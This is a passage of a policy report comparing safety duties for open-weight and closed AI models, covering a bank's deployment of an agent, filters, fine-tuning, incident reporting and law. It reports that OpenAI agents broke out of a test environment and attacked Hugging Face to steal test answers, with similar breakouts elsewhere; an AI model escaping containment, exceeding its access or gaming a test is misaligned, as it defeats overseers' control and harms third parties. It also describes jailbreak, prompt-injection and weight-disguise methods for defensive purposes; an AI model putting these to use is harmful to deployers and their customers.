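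A temporary restriction can also become permanent. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. In the worked example, the trial is valuable because the developer sometimes withholds a model, so a permanent restriction may be the right result. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today could become safe enough to open later, as defences improve. But the developer would have to reconsider its decision, and a company that earns money from exclusive access may delay doing so.

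Developers could reduce this problem by announcing when they will review a restriction and what evidence would lead them to lift it. Anthropic promised to report on Glasswing's findings within 90 days. It said wider access to models like Mythos would depend on robust safeguards against cyber misuse, but gave no date and no test for those safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had built such safeguards. Less than two weeks later, it had released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that also blocked a good deal of harmless work. Without a published test, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had settled for less precise ones.

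## What can organisations that deploy a model do?

Organisations that deploy a model still have to decide what it may do in their own businesses, however carefully the developer released it. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, block lost cards, refund fees and make payments. It starts with a closed model, accessed through a provider's API. A year later it switches to an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on its own servers. The bank has already assessed the agent's impact on customers, and the table shows who does the remaining work in each case.

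| Task | Model behind an API | Model on the bank's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | The bank compares services and contracts | The bank compares models, licences and the hardware they need |
| Checking the files | The provider | The bank |
| Testing for customer service | The bank | The bank |
| Adding filters | The provider runs its own, and the bank adds others for banking | The bank chooses, runs and updates all of them |
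| Limiting tools and permissions | The bank | The bank |
| Approving costly actions | The bank's staff | The bank's staff |
| Logging | The provider records requests, and the bank records what the agent did | The bank |
| Updating | The provider changes the model, and the bank retests the agent | The bank finds, tests and installs each new version |
| Switching off | The bank or the provider | The bank |

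### Choosing a model and checking the files

If the bank uses an API, it sends its customers' messages to another company. Before signing a contract, it needs to know where the provider processes those messages, how long the provider keeps them and who can read them. The provider stores and secures the weights, so the bank has no model files to check. The bank should still ask for a fixed version of the model and for notice of changes.

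The bank also comes to depend on its supplier, and other banks may depend on the same one. The Bank of England's survey of financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. Tech Monitor reported that the three largest providers supplied 44 per cent of the AI models and 73 per cent of the cloud services. The trade body techUK's report *Agents of Change* (2026) calls on financial firms to keep mapping these dependencies and planning for substitutes.

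Moving to its own servers keeps customers' messages inside the bank and ends its dependence on the model provider. If it rents the servers, it still depends on a cloud company. But the bank can consider only models it can afford to run. It could probably host the compressed version of Inkling-Small but would struggle with Kimi K3.

The bank then has to make sure it has the right files. It should download them from the developer's own page and record the exact version. It should choose a file format that holds only data, because some older formats can run hidden code when opened. Next, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, the bank has the file that the developer published, but that file could still contain a backdoor from training, which a hash cannot reveal.

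### Testing the agent on the bank's own tasks

A good score on a general safety test is weak evidence that a customer can't talk an agent into an improper refund. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of risk much more directly. It simulates 31 financial workflows, such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers, with databases that the agents can change. Compliance professionals and security researchers designed attacks on 107 weaknesses, AI models wrote variations, and experts checked the results. The test combines the resulting 856 attacks with 107 ordinary requests.

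Yang and colleagues checked what the agent had done, including changes to the databases, as well as what it wrote. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 per cent against Qwen3-Max. Asking the agent to play a role usually worked better than disguising a request in code. Even with Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of the eight attack techniques worked on 26 per cent of the weaknesses.

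Developers have since released newer models, so the bank shouldn't choose a model from this ranking. But it can copy the method, using invented accounts, staff who play fraudsters, and a check of the ledger after each conversation. The test also needs plenty of ordinary requests, to catch an agent that refuses every refund.

The bank has to do this whichever model it uses. If it uses an API, it should warn the provider first, because the provider could mistake a day of simulated fraud for real abuse and suspend the account. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can attack its copy as often as it likes.

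### Adding filters

The provider of a hosted model usually runs and updates its own classifiers, but these mostly screen for harms that concern the provider, such as help with weapons. They are unlikely to detect a bank's agent telling one customer about another's mortgage, so the bank has to add that check itself. When the bank moves to running a model on its own servers, it has to supply the other filters too.

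Deployers do not have to build their own safety filters from nothing, because several developers publish guard models, open-weight models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise a set list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead checks each message against a policy the deployer has written and gives a verdict with its reasoning. A bank, for example, could write a rule against discussing other people's accounts and change it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects and for developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier.

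OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b classified 46.3 per cent of test messages correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. A message counted as correctly classified only if the model applied several policies at once and got every one right. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can perform better, and warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model assesses.

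*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers, including general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models against their financial attacks. The table compares results from the two studies.

| Guard model | Harmful requests caught in BELLS-O | Harmless requests flagged in BELLS-O | Attacks caught in FinVault | Ordinary requests flagged in FinVault |
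|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 89.0% | 0% | 22.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The BELLS-O figures come from clear-cut cases, since Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests. The FinVault attacks look much more like normal business. A request to approve a "test transaction" contains nothing violent or hateful, and whether it is improper depends on the bank's rules. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the result also depends on how well the tester wrote the policy.

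If the bank receives 5,000 harmless messages a day, a filter with Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate in BELLS-O would flag about 100 of them. At the FinVault rate, it would flag about 1,500. The bank therefore can't choose a filter from a public ranking alone and should try several on its own past messages.

An organisation may also need different filters for different attacks. In BELLS-O, every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3 per cent of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9 per cent of these harmless prompts. General-purpose models usually did better on jailbreaks, though they were slower. Specialised tools did best against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. PIGuard caught 92.1 per cent of these attacks with a false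 alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2 per cent. A fraudster could use prompt injection against a bank by putting instructions in the reference line of a payment.

Where the filter runs also affects privacy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for keeping agents to their assigned role, notes that using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic means sending requests to outside servers. If the bank moved its agent in-house for privacy but used one of these models as its filter, it would still send customers' messages to another company. Qwen3-VL-30B, which could run locally, approved 96 to 99 per cent of legitimate requests.

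### Limiting what the agent can do

Some attacks will get past the filters, so the bank also has to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts. If 7 per cent succeed and each success yields €5,000, the bank loses €350,000. If the agent is easier to fool and half the attempts succeed, but the bank's software caps each payment at €50, the loss is €25,000. In this example, the payment limit matters far more than the choice of model.

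The limit should sit in ordinary software between the agent and the bank's systems. A clever customer might persuade a model to ignore an instruction such as "never refund more than €50", but a payment program can simply reject the transaction. It can also take the customer's identity from the secure login instead of relying on an account number that the agent supplies. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested fixed rules of this kind by wrapping them around agents' tools and comparing the number of policy violations with and without them. Some rules needed information that the original tools did not collect, so the researchers changed 6 of the 16 tools in one benchmark and 6 of the 8 in another. Such rules work only for requirements that a programmer can state exactly, such as a maximum refund. A program can't easily check whether the agent explained a loan fairly.

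The bank can also divide the work among separate components. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant in which one model screens each message, a classifier works out what the customer wants, and separate agents carry out tasks such as payments. With this design, the part that answers questions about opening hours does not need access to customers' money. *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, similarly recommends giving each agent its own verified identity, a defined role and permissions for its particular task.

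A person should decide whether the agent takes costly or irreversible actions. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 refunds a week and 3 per cent are for more than €50. If the bank sends only those to staff, they have 60 to examine, but if it sends all 2,000, they will probably start approving them without looking. The reviewer also needs to see the transaction in the bank's own records, because a deceived agent may write a convincing but false summary.

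None of this changes when the bank moves to its own servers, provided it keeps the same limits. It does need to repeat its tests, because the new model may use the same tools differently.

### Keeping records and updating

The bank should record which version of the model handled each conversation, what the customer wrote, which tools the agent used, who approved its actions and what changed in the accounts. An API provider can see the requests but usually not what happened inside the bank, so its records can't replace the bank's own. However, the provider may notice the same attack on several customers and block it for all of them. A bank that runs its own model would have to learn about the attack from somebody else.

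API customers get fixes automatically, but an update can also change how a bank's AI agent treats refunds. The bank could run the same 500 test conversations every morning. If the agent normally fails about five and suddenly fails 22, the bank has good reason to suspect a change and can pause payments while it investigates.

A model on the bank's own servers stays the same, faults included, until the bank replaces it. Somebody has to watch for announcements from the developer, check the new files, repeat the tests and install the update, and do the same for the guard models and the software that runs them. If the bank has nobody to do this, its version gradually becomes outdated.

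### When harmless training weakens refusals

The bank may want to fine-tune its model on good answers from its own staff, so that the agent knows the bank's products and writes in its style. None of this material is harmful, but training on it can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models using only harmless data (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples of everyday requests with helpful answers, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

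Fine-tuning on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on school maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. A bank's customer-service conversations look more like general instructions and answers. But the type of data does not reliably predict whether refusals will weaken. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on medical exam questions, and 33 to 38 per cent of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with at most 1.4 per cent in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Different training settings or tests probably explain the gap.

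Even repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points. The bank therefore has to test the exact weights it will install, because a test of an earlier training run may give a very different result.

The score from that test can be misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved, and the two larger models finished about as safe as they had started. Some models that had learned to answer quiz questions with a single letter or word also answered harmful questions that way, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A bank that looked only at the score could mistake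 a broken model for a dangerous one, so people should also read a sample of the answers.

Weakened refusals may take little work to repair. Cao and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations using probes, the simple formulas that some hosts use for monitoring. In all 138 versions, the probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the request. The signal had weakened only where the model starts its answer. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved the model's recognition of harm but made that recognition less likely to lead to a refusal.

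*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that uses the original model. The method compares the original model's internal calculations for harmful and harmless requests, finds the difference that leads to refusal, and strengthens that pattern in the fine-tuned weights. In a simplified trial on a medical version of Llama 2, this reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31 to 4 per cent. The full method changes only the part of the calculation most active on harmful requests, which is meant to protect the model's other skills.

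The bank can use this method only if it has the weights. If it fine-tunes the model on the provider's service, it would have to rely on the provider to repair the model, though the provider's filters would still apply to the fine-tuned model.

### Switching the agent off

The agent may start doing something that the bank needs to stop at once. The quickest way is to cancel the agent's access to the bank's systems, which works wherever the model runs. Payments already on their way are harder to stop, so a short delay on large ones gives staff time to cancel them. The bank also needs enough people to answer customers while the agent is off.

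If the bank uses a model through an API, the provider can also switch the agent off. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, every business that had built on it needed a replacement. The bank could keep a second model ready, but it would have to test that one as well, since the same instructions may produce different behaviour. Running the model on its own servers avoids this risk, but then no provider will notice a fault and withdraw the model.

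The safer arrangement depends largely on the bank. A small bank without specialist staff would probably miss updates and run weak filters, so an API may suit it better, even though it would then depend on a supplier. A large bank with its own security team has more to gain from privacy and a stable model. Poorly designed permissions could cancel out the advantage in either case.

### Cloud hosts and model-sharing sites

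The bank could also rent an open-weight model from a cloud host and use it through an API. The bank then doesn't have to run the servers, and it can move to another host with the same model if the first one's service is poor. But customers' messages leave the bank again, and the bank has to ask which filters the host runs, as these may differ from the developer's.

The non-profit Partnership on AI prepared *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* after a workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub in April 2024. The paper assigns 15 safety measures among model providers, adapters who modify models, hosting services, and application developers. The bank is an application developer, and it also becomes an adapter when it fine-tunes the model.

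A hosting service that runs a model can see how customers use it. Partnership on AI therefore expects the service to monitor that use and enforce its terms, much as the developer of a closed model would. A site that only offers files for download can't see how people use them, but it can check whether the documentation is complete, take reports of abuse, hide or remove models made for harm, and suspend the people who upload them. Hugging Face, for example, scans files for malware, lets publishers require users to request access, and labels some material as not suitable for all audiences.

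These powers do not extend to copies that people have already downloaded. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts, but this could only make the model harder to find. Blocking access still matters for users who would not search for the model elsewhere.

Partnership on AI also considers having sites review a model's documentation before it goes online. This could keep some harmful models from spreading. However, developers often publish many small revisions, and waiting for approval each time would slow them down. A site that approved every upload might also look more like a publisher, with more responsibility for what it carries. Reviewing only models that meet certain criteria, as Partnership on AI suggests, would reduce both problems.

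### How many deployers take these steps?

Most companies that use AI agents seem to be at an early stage in governing them. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Of these, 74 per cent expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21 per cent said their organisation had a mature system for governing them, with features such as clear limits on agents' decisions, live monitoring and audit trails.

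Deloitte sells advice on this subject, and respondents judged their own companies. "Mature" is also a broad term, so a company might carefully limit its agents' payments and still answer no. The figure is better evidence of how unprepared managers feel than of how many agents run without limits.

The Bank of England found in 2024 that 75 per cent of British financial firms used some form of AI, but most of today's agents did not exist then. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions new survey work by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to update the figures.

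Open-weight models may add to the problem. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that companies adopt them for lower costs, privacy and control, but that many do not deal with the risks. This is a columnist's judgement, but it fits the example of the bank, which took on several of its provider's jobs when it moved to its own servers.

Teams that already have agents in use seem to rely heavily on practical limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 such teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. It found that teams made their agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, and less through advances in algorithms. Teams that get agents into use are probably more careful than average, so this is better evidence of what works than of what most companies do.

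## Who should be told about flaws and incidents?

Everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, such as a bank running its own copy, needs to hear about new attacks. Information about flaws therefore has to reach many more people than when one company hosts the model.

| Information | Sender | Receiver | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation: intended uses, test results, known weaknesses | The developer | Deployers and users, before they start | Choose a suitable model and add safeguards where it is weak |
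| Flaw report: the steps that reproduce a fault, and the model version | Users, deployers and outside researchers | The developer | Repair the hosted service or publish a corrected version |
| Incident report: what happened, when, and who suffered harm | Mainly the developer | A public authority | Investigate, warn others and look for patterns across companies |
| Warning: a new jailbreak, an attacker's methods or a worrying capability | A developer | Other developers | Check their own models and accounts for the same problem |

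### Documentation before release

Most developers publish a model card, which describes what a model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it tends to fail. A system card covers the whole product, including filters and account checks. OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss and a system card for the hosted GPT-6 Astra. Both can go out of date. A host may change a filter a week after describing it, and the card for an open-weight model may no longer be accurate once somebody fine-tunes the weights.

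The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the licence, technical design, intended uses, training data and energy use. Developers normally have 14 days to give a company that builds on their model the documentation it needs. The code encourages but does not require developers to publish the form. It exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

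Developers vary widely in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024.

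In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every area. Some of this advantage is automatic, because anyone with the weights can work out a model's size and design. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about their models. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, which alone contributed 19 points to the five-company average. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also release weights but were in the bottom half, with Alibaba scoring 26 and DeepSeek 32. A deployer can therefore have all of a model's weights and still know little about how the developer made it.

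Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, found that developers increasingly share information privately and that public documentation of their models' impacts is uneven. Private sharing works for regulators and for customers with a contract, but it does little for someone who downloaded a model and has no relationship with its developer.

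### One flaw in two models

Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in an email makes an AI agent forward the user's inbox to a stranger. A useful flaw report would give the exact sentence, the model version and the agent's tools. It would also say how often the attack works, since a model can respond differently to the same text. The custom, borrowed from software security, is for the researcher to tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish.

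Researchers who look for flaws take a risk, because doing so can break a service's terms of use. Developers that sign the EU code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate against outside testers who act in good faith, handle data responsibly and do not disrupt the service. They also agree to let testers publish their findings within 30 business days, unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

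If the model is closed, the developer might reproduce the attack and filter out the sentence for every customer on the same day. It can also search its logs for the sentence, warn the customers whose agents received it, and train the next version to resist similar attacks. By the time the researcher publishes, the original sentence no longer works, although a reworded one might.

If the model is open-weight, the developer can train a corrected version and publish it with a warning. The old copies will still forward people's emails, and attackers can learn from the warning a method that works on all of them. The developer could reduce this risk by first telling the companies that host the model, which can add a filter before the details become public. But the developer usually has no list of everyone else who downloaded the weights. If it required people to request access through the sharing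 site, it could contact them, but the model would be less convenient and less private to use.

The repair also does not pass to derived models, which other people made by fine-tuning the old version. Their makers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. Suppose a sharing site has 300 derived models, and 240 of them name the original as their source. The developer contacts the makers of those 240, who replace 150 of them. The makers of the other 90 do nothing, and the developer does not know about the remaining 60, so half of the derived models still have the flaw.

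### Finding the affected copies

Provenance tools are meant to find those 60. The simplest is the ancestry record itself, which sites such as Hugging Face let people add when they upload a model. The record is easy to create and search, but it depends on uploaders filling it in honestly. A hash, the short fingerprint that deployers use to check a download, finds only exact copies.

Comparing the weights works better for modified copies. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model remains much more similar to its ancestor than two separately trained models are to each other. Someone can try to hide the connection by shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, but some tests account for this. The comparison is impossible if the suspected copy runs on a private server.

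For that case, a developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can then test a suspected copy through its API. But further fine-tuning can erase the fingerprint, and a host can filter out the unusual answer once it learns what to look for. Neither method reliably detects a distilled model, because it shares no weights with the original.

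These tools are therefore much better at finding careless copies than deliberately disguised ones. Casper and colleagues include provenance and forensics among the areas of open-weight safety with unsolved technical problems. But imperfect tools can still save a lot of work. Suppose a site holds 200,000 models, and a comparison of weights finds 54 of the 60 unlabelled copies while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the rest. The site would then have to try the researcher's sentence on only about 74 models, to check for any that lost the flaw during fine-tuning.

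### Reporting incidents to authorities

A flaw becomes an incident when it causes harm, or comes close enough that an authority wants to know. Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues noted, but governments have started to require some practices by law, including incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover incident reporting. The table gives the deadlines for a first report under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect on 1 January 2027) and the EU code.

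| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

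California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, evidence that the model was involved, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause. Developers can send some of this later, in updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and in a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A short report is quicker to complete during a crisis, but an authority would struggle to learn from it how to prevent the next incident.

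The threshold for reporting matters even more than the form. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

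Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and those did not trigger the law either. OpenAI disclosed its own incident and has since asked California for stronger rules. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to better fit an attack that injured nobody but broke into another company's systems.

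Even a strict reporting law might not have helped Hugging Face in time. KQED reports that the company detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to notice what its agents were doing and get in touch immediately. A report to the state would have been more useful to other developers running similar tests, if the state passed on the lesson.

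There is a case for collecting reports of near misses too, as aviation regulators do, because disasters are rare and near misses often have the same causes. But a low reporting threshold could give a small office more trivial reports than it can handle. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how to sort incident information as one of California's main design choices. It also concludes that the state still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

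California has not yet published a count of the incident reports it received in 2026. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code sets 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report to the legislature. A low count would be hard to interpret because it could mean that few incidents happened, developers failed to report them, or most fell below the reporting threshold.

### When the developer cannot see use

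Without usage logs, the developer of an open-weight model usually learns about an incident from someone else. The EU code therefore tells developers to consult police and media reports, social media, academic research and incident databases, and to give deployers and users a way to report problems to the developer or directly to the authorities.

The code's deadlines run from the moment the developer knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. If a developer reads on 3 March that criminals used its open-weight model to shut down part of a power network, it has until 5 March to send a first report. It can identify the model, describe known flaws, and say whether its own testers can make the original weights carry out a similar attack. It probably cannot supply the criminals' prompts or establish whether they had fine-tuned the model. The code allows for these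 gaps, since developers report to the best of their knowledge and state what is missing.

If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer learns of an incident, the developer could have an incentive not to look for incidents, which is one reason the code also requires monitoring after release. But much of the evidence the developer lacks will be in the records of whoever ran the model. California lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Public reporting could matter most for open-weight models, because a victim or a deployer may know about the harm long before the developer does.

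### Warnings between developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a developer that discovers one can help its rivals by warning them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that receives a warning can test its own models, adjust its classifiers and look for the same behaviour among its customers.

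Several of these companies have published model weights, so the agreement is not limited to closed models. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, did not sign it, and neither did Mistral or xAI.

Sharing warnings about jailbreaks within a small group has advantages. Members have to trust one another not to leak a working jailbreak, and American developers are unlikely to trust companies that their government accuses of copying their models. A warning is also less useful to an open-weight developer, which can repair only its next version. But companies that host open-weight models could use the warning to update their filters immediately. If they never receive it, attackers can switch to models whose hosts don't know about the jailbreak.

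Developers can also exchange information without the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Both published the results, so other developers could learn from them too. Rivals can run such tests on open-weight models without asking the developer.

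### When to keep a discovery secret

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected algorithms.

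Both companies urged people to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics without the same weaknesses and should withstand quantum computers. The companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

The case for withholding the rest is much like the case for delaying the details of a flaw in an open-weight model. The vulnerable software runs on many machines that no single company can update, so a published method would help attackers until the software is replaced. Defenders can start replacing it without knowing the method. Anthropic has been more open when no production system was affected, as in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher.

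Secrecy has drawbacks, though. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot check this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that official notices on 2 December were hard to reconcile. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but still some way off. Even then, somebody could record encrypted messages now and read them later, so an organisation that must protect secrets for decades would want to know which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief also objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property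 of two companies and the officials they consult.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. People responsible for vulnerable systems need time to assess a discovery and prepare a fix. But cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser argues that if legitimate researchers slow down, their adversaries can still find the same weaknesses. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

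Her argument also suggests that secrecy can help only for a limited time. If other people can make the same discovery, withholding it allows time for repairs but does not remove the danger. Outsiders cannot estimate how much time, partly because the companies have withheld the dates. The best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by months rather than years, so an attacker with a downloaded model might find the same weaknesses before slower organisations have replaced their cryptography. The joint statement did not include a deadline for publishing the methods. Such a deadline, which is customary for software flaws, would give those organisations a reason to hurry and let other cryptographers check the findings.

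## What does the law require of open and closed models?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to disclose about the weaknesses they found in cryptography. Governments have started to require some other safety measures by law. They have had to decide whether a developer that publishes its model weights should have the same duties as one that keeps them private. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

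| Rules | Status | Does openness change the developer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, a free and open-source release removes some documentation duties |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
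| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | No duties yet for anyone |
| China's export controls on AI | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime | Yes, published technology is exempt and open-source exports get simpler licensing |

### The EU's basic duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the developer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its weights to a sharing site is the provider, and the site is not. This is true even if the developer gives the model away or is based outside Europe. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the duties. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it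 internally for work that is essential to a product or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion weights typically reach that level. A chess program would not count even if its training took ten times as many operations, because it can't generate any of these.

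The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative. The Commission reasons that these models help research and that publishing the weights, design and instructions for use provides considerable transparency. But nobody can read the training data from the weights, so these providers still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

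Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this. Meta's Llama licences fail because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A research-only licence would fail too, so a developer that let only verified researchers download a model, as Özcan and colleagues suggest for some models, would have to do the full paperwork. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. It also treats a model as monetised while people can reach it only through the provider's paid service. A developer that starts with a paid API, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, therefore probably cannot use the exemption until it publishes the weights.

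### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Publishing such a model's weights makes it easier to inspect but does not stop someone from using it in a cyberattack.

Under the main test, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10²⁵ would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Reaching 10²³, the level for an ordinary general-purpose model, would cost about $140,000. A university group might be able to afford $140,000, but an organisation that can afford $14 million can probably also pay for the work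 of writing documentation.

The provider has to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The duty to notify can therefore start months before the provider decides whether to publish the weights. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the computing power used, but not that safeguards make it harmless. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, so a model with good refusal training still counts as posing that risk.

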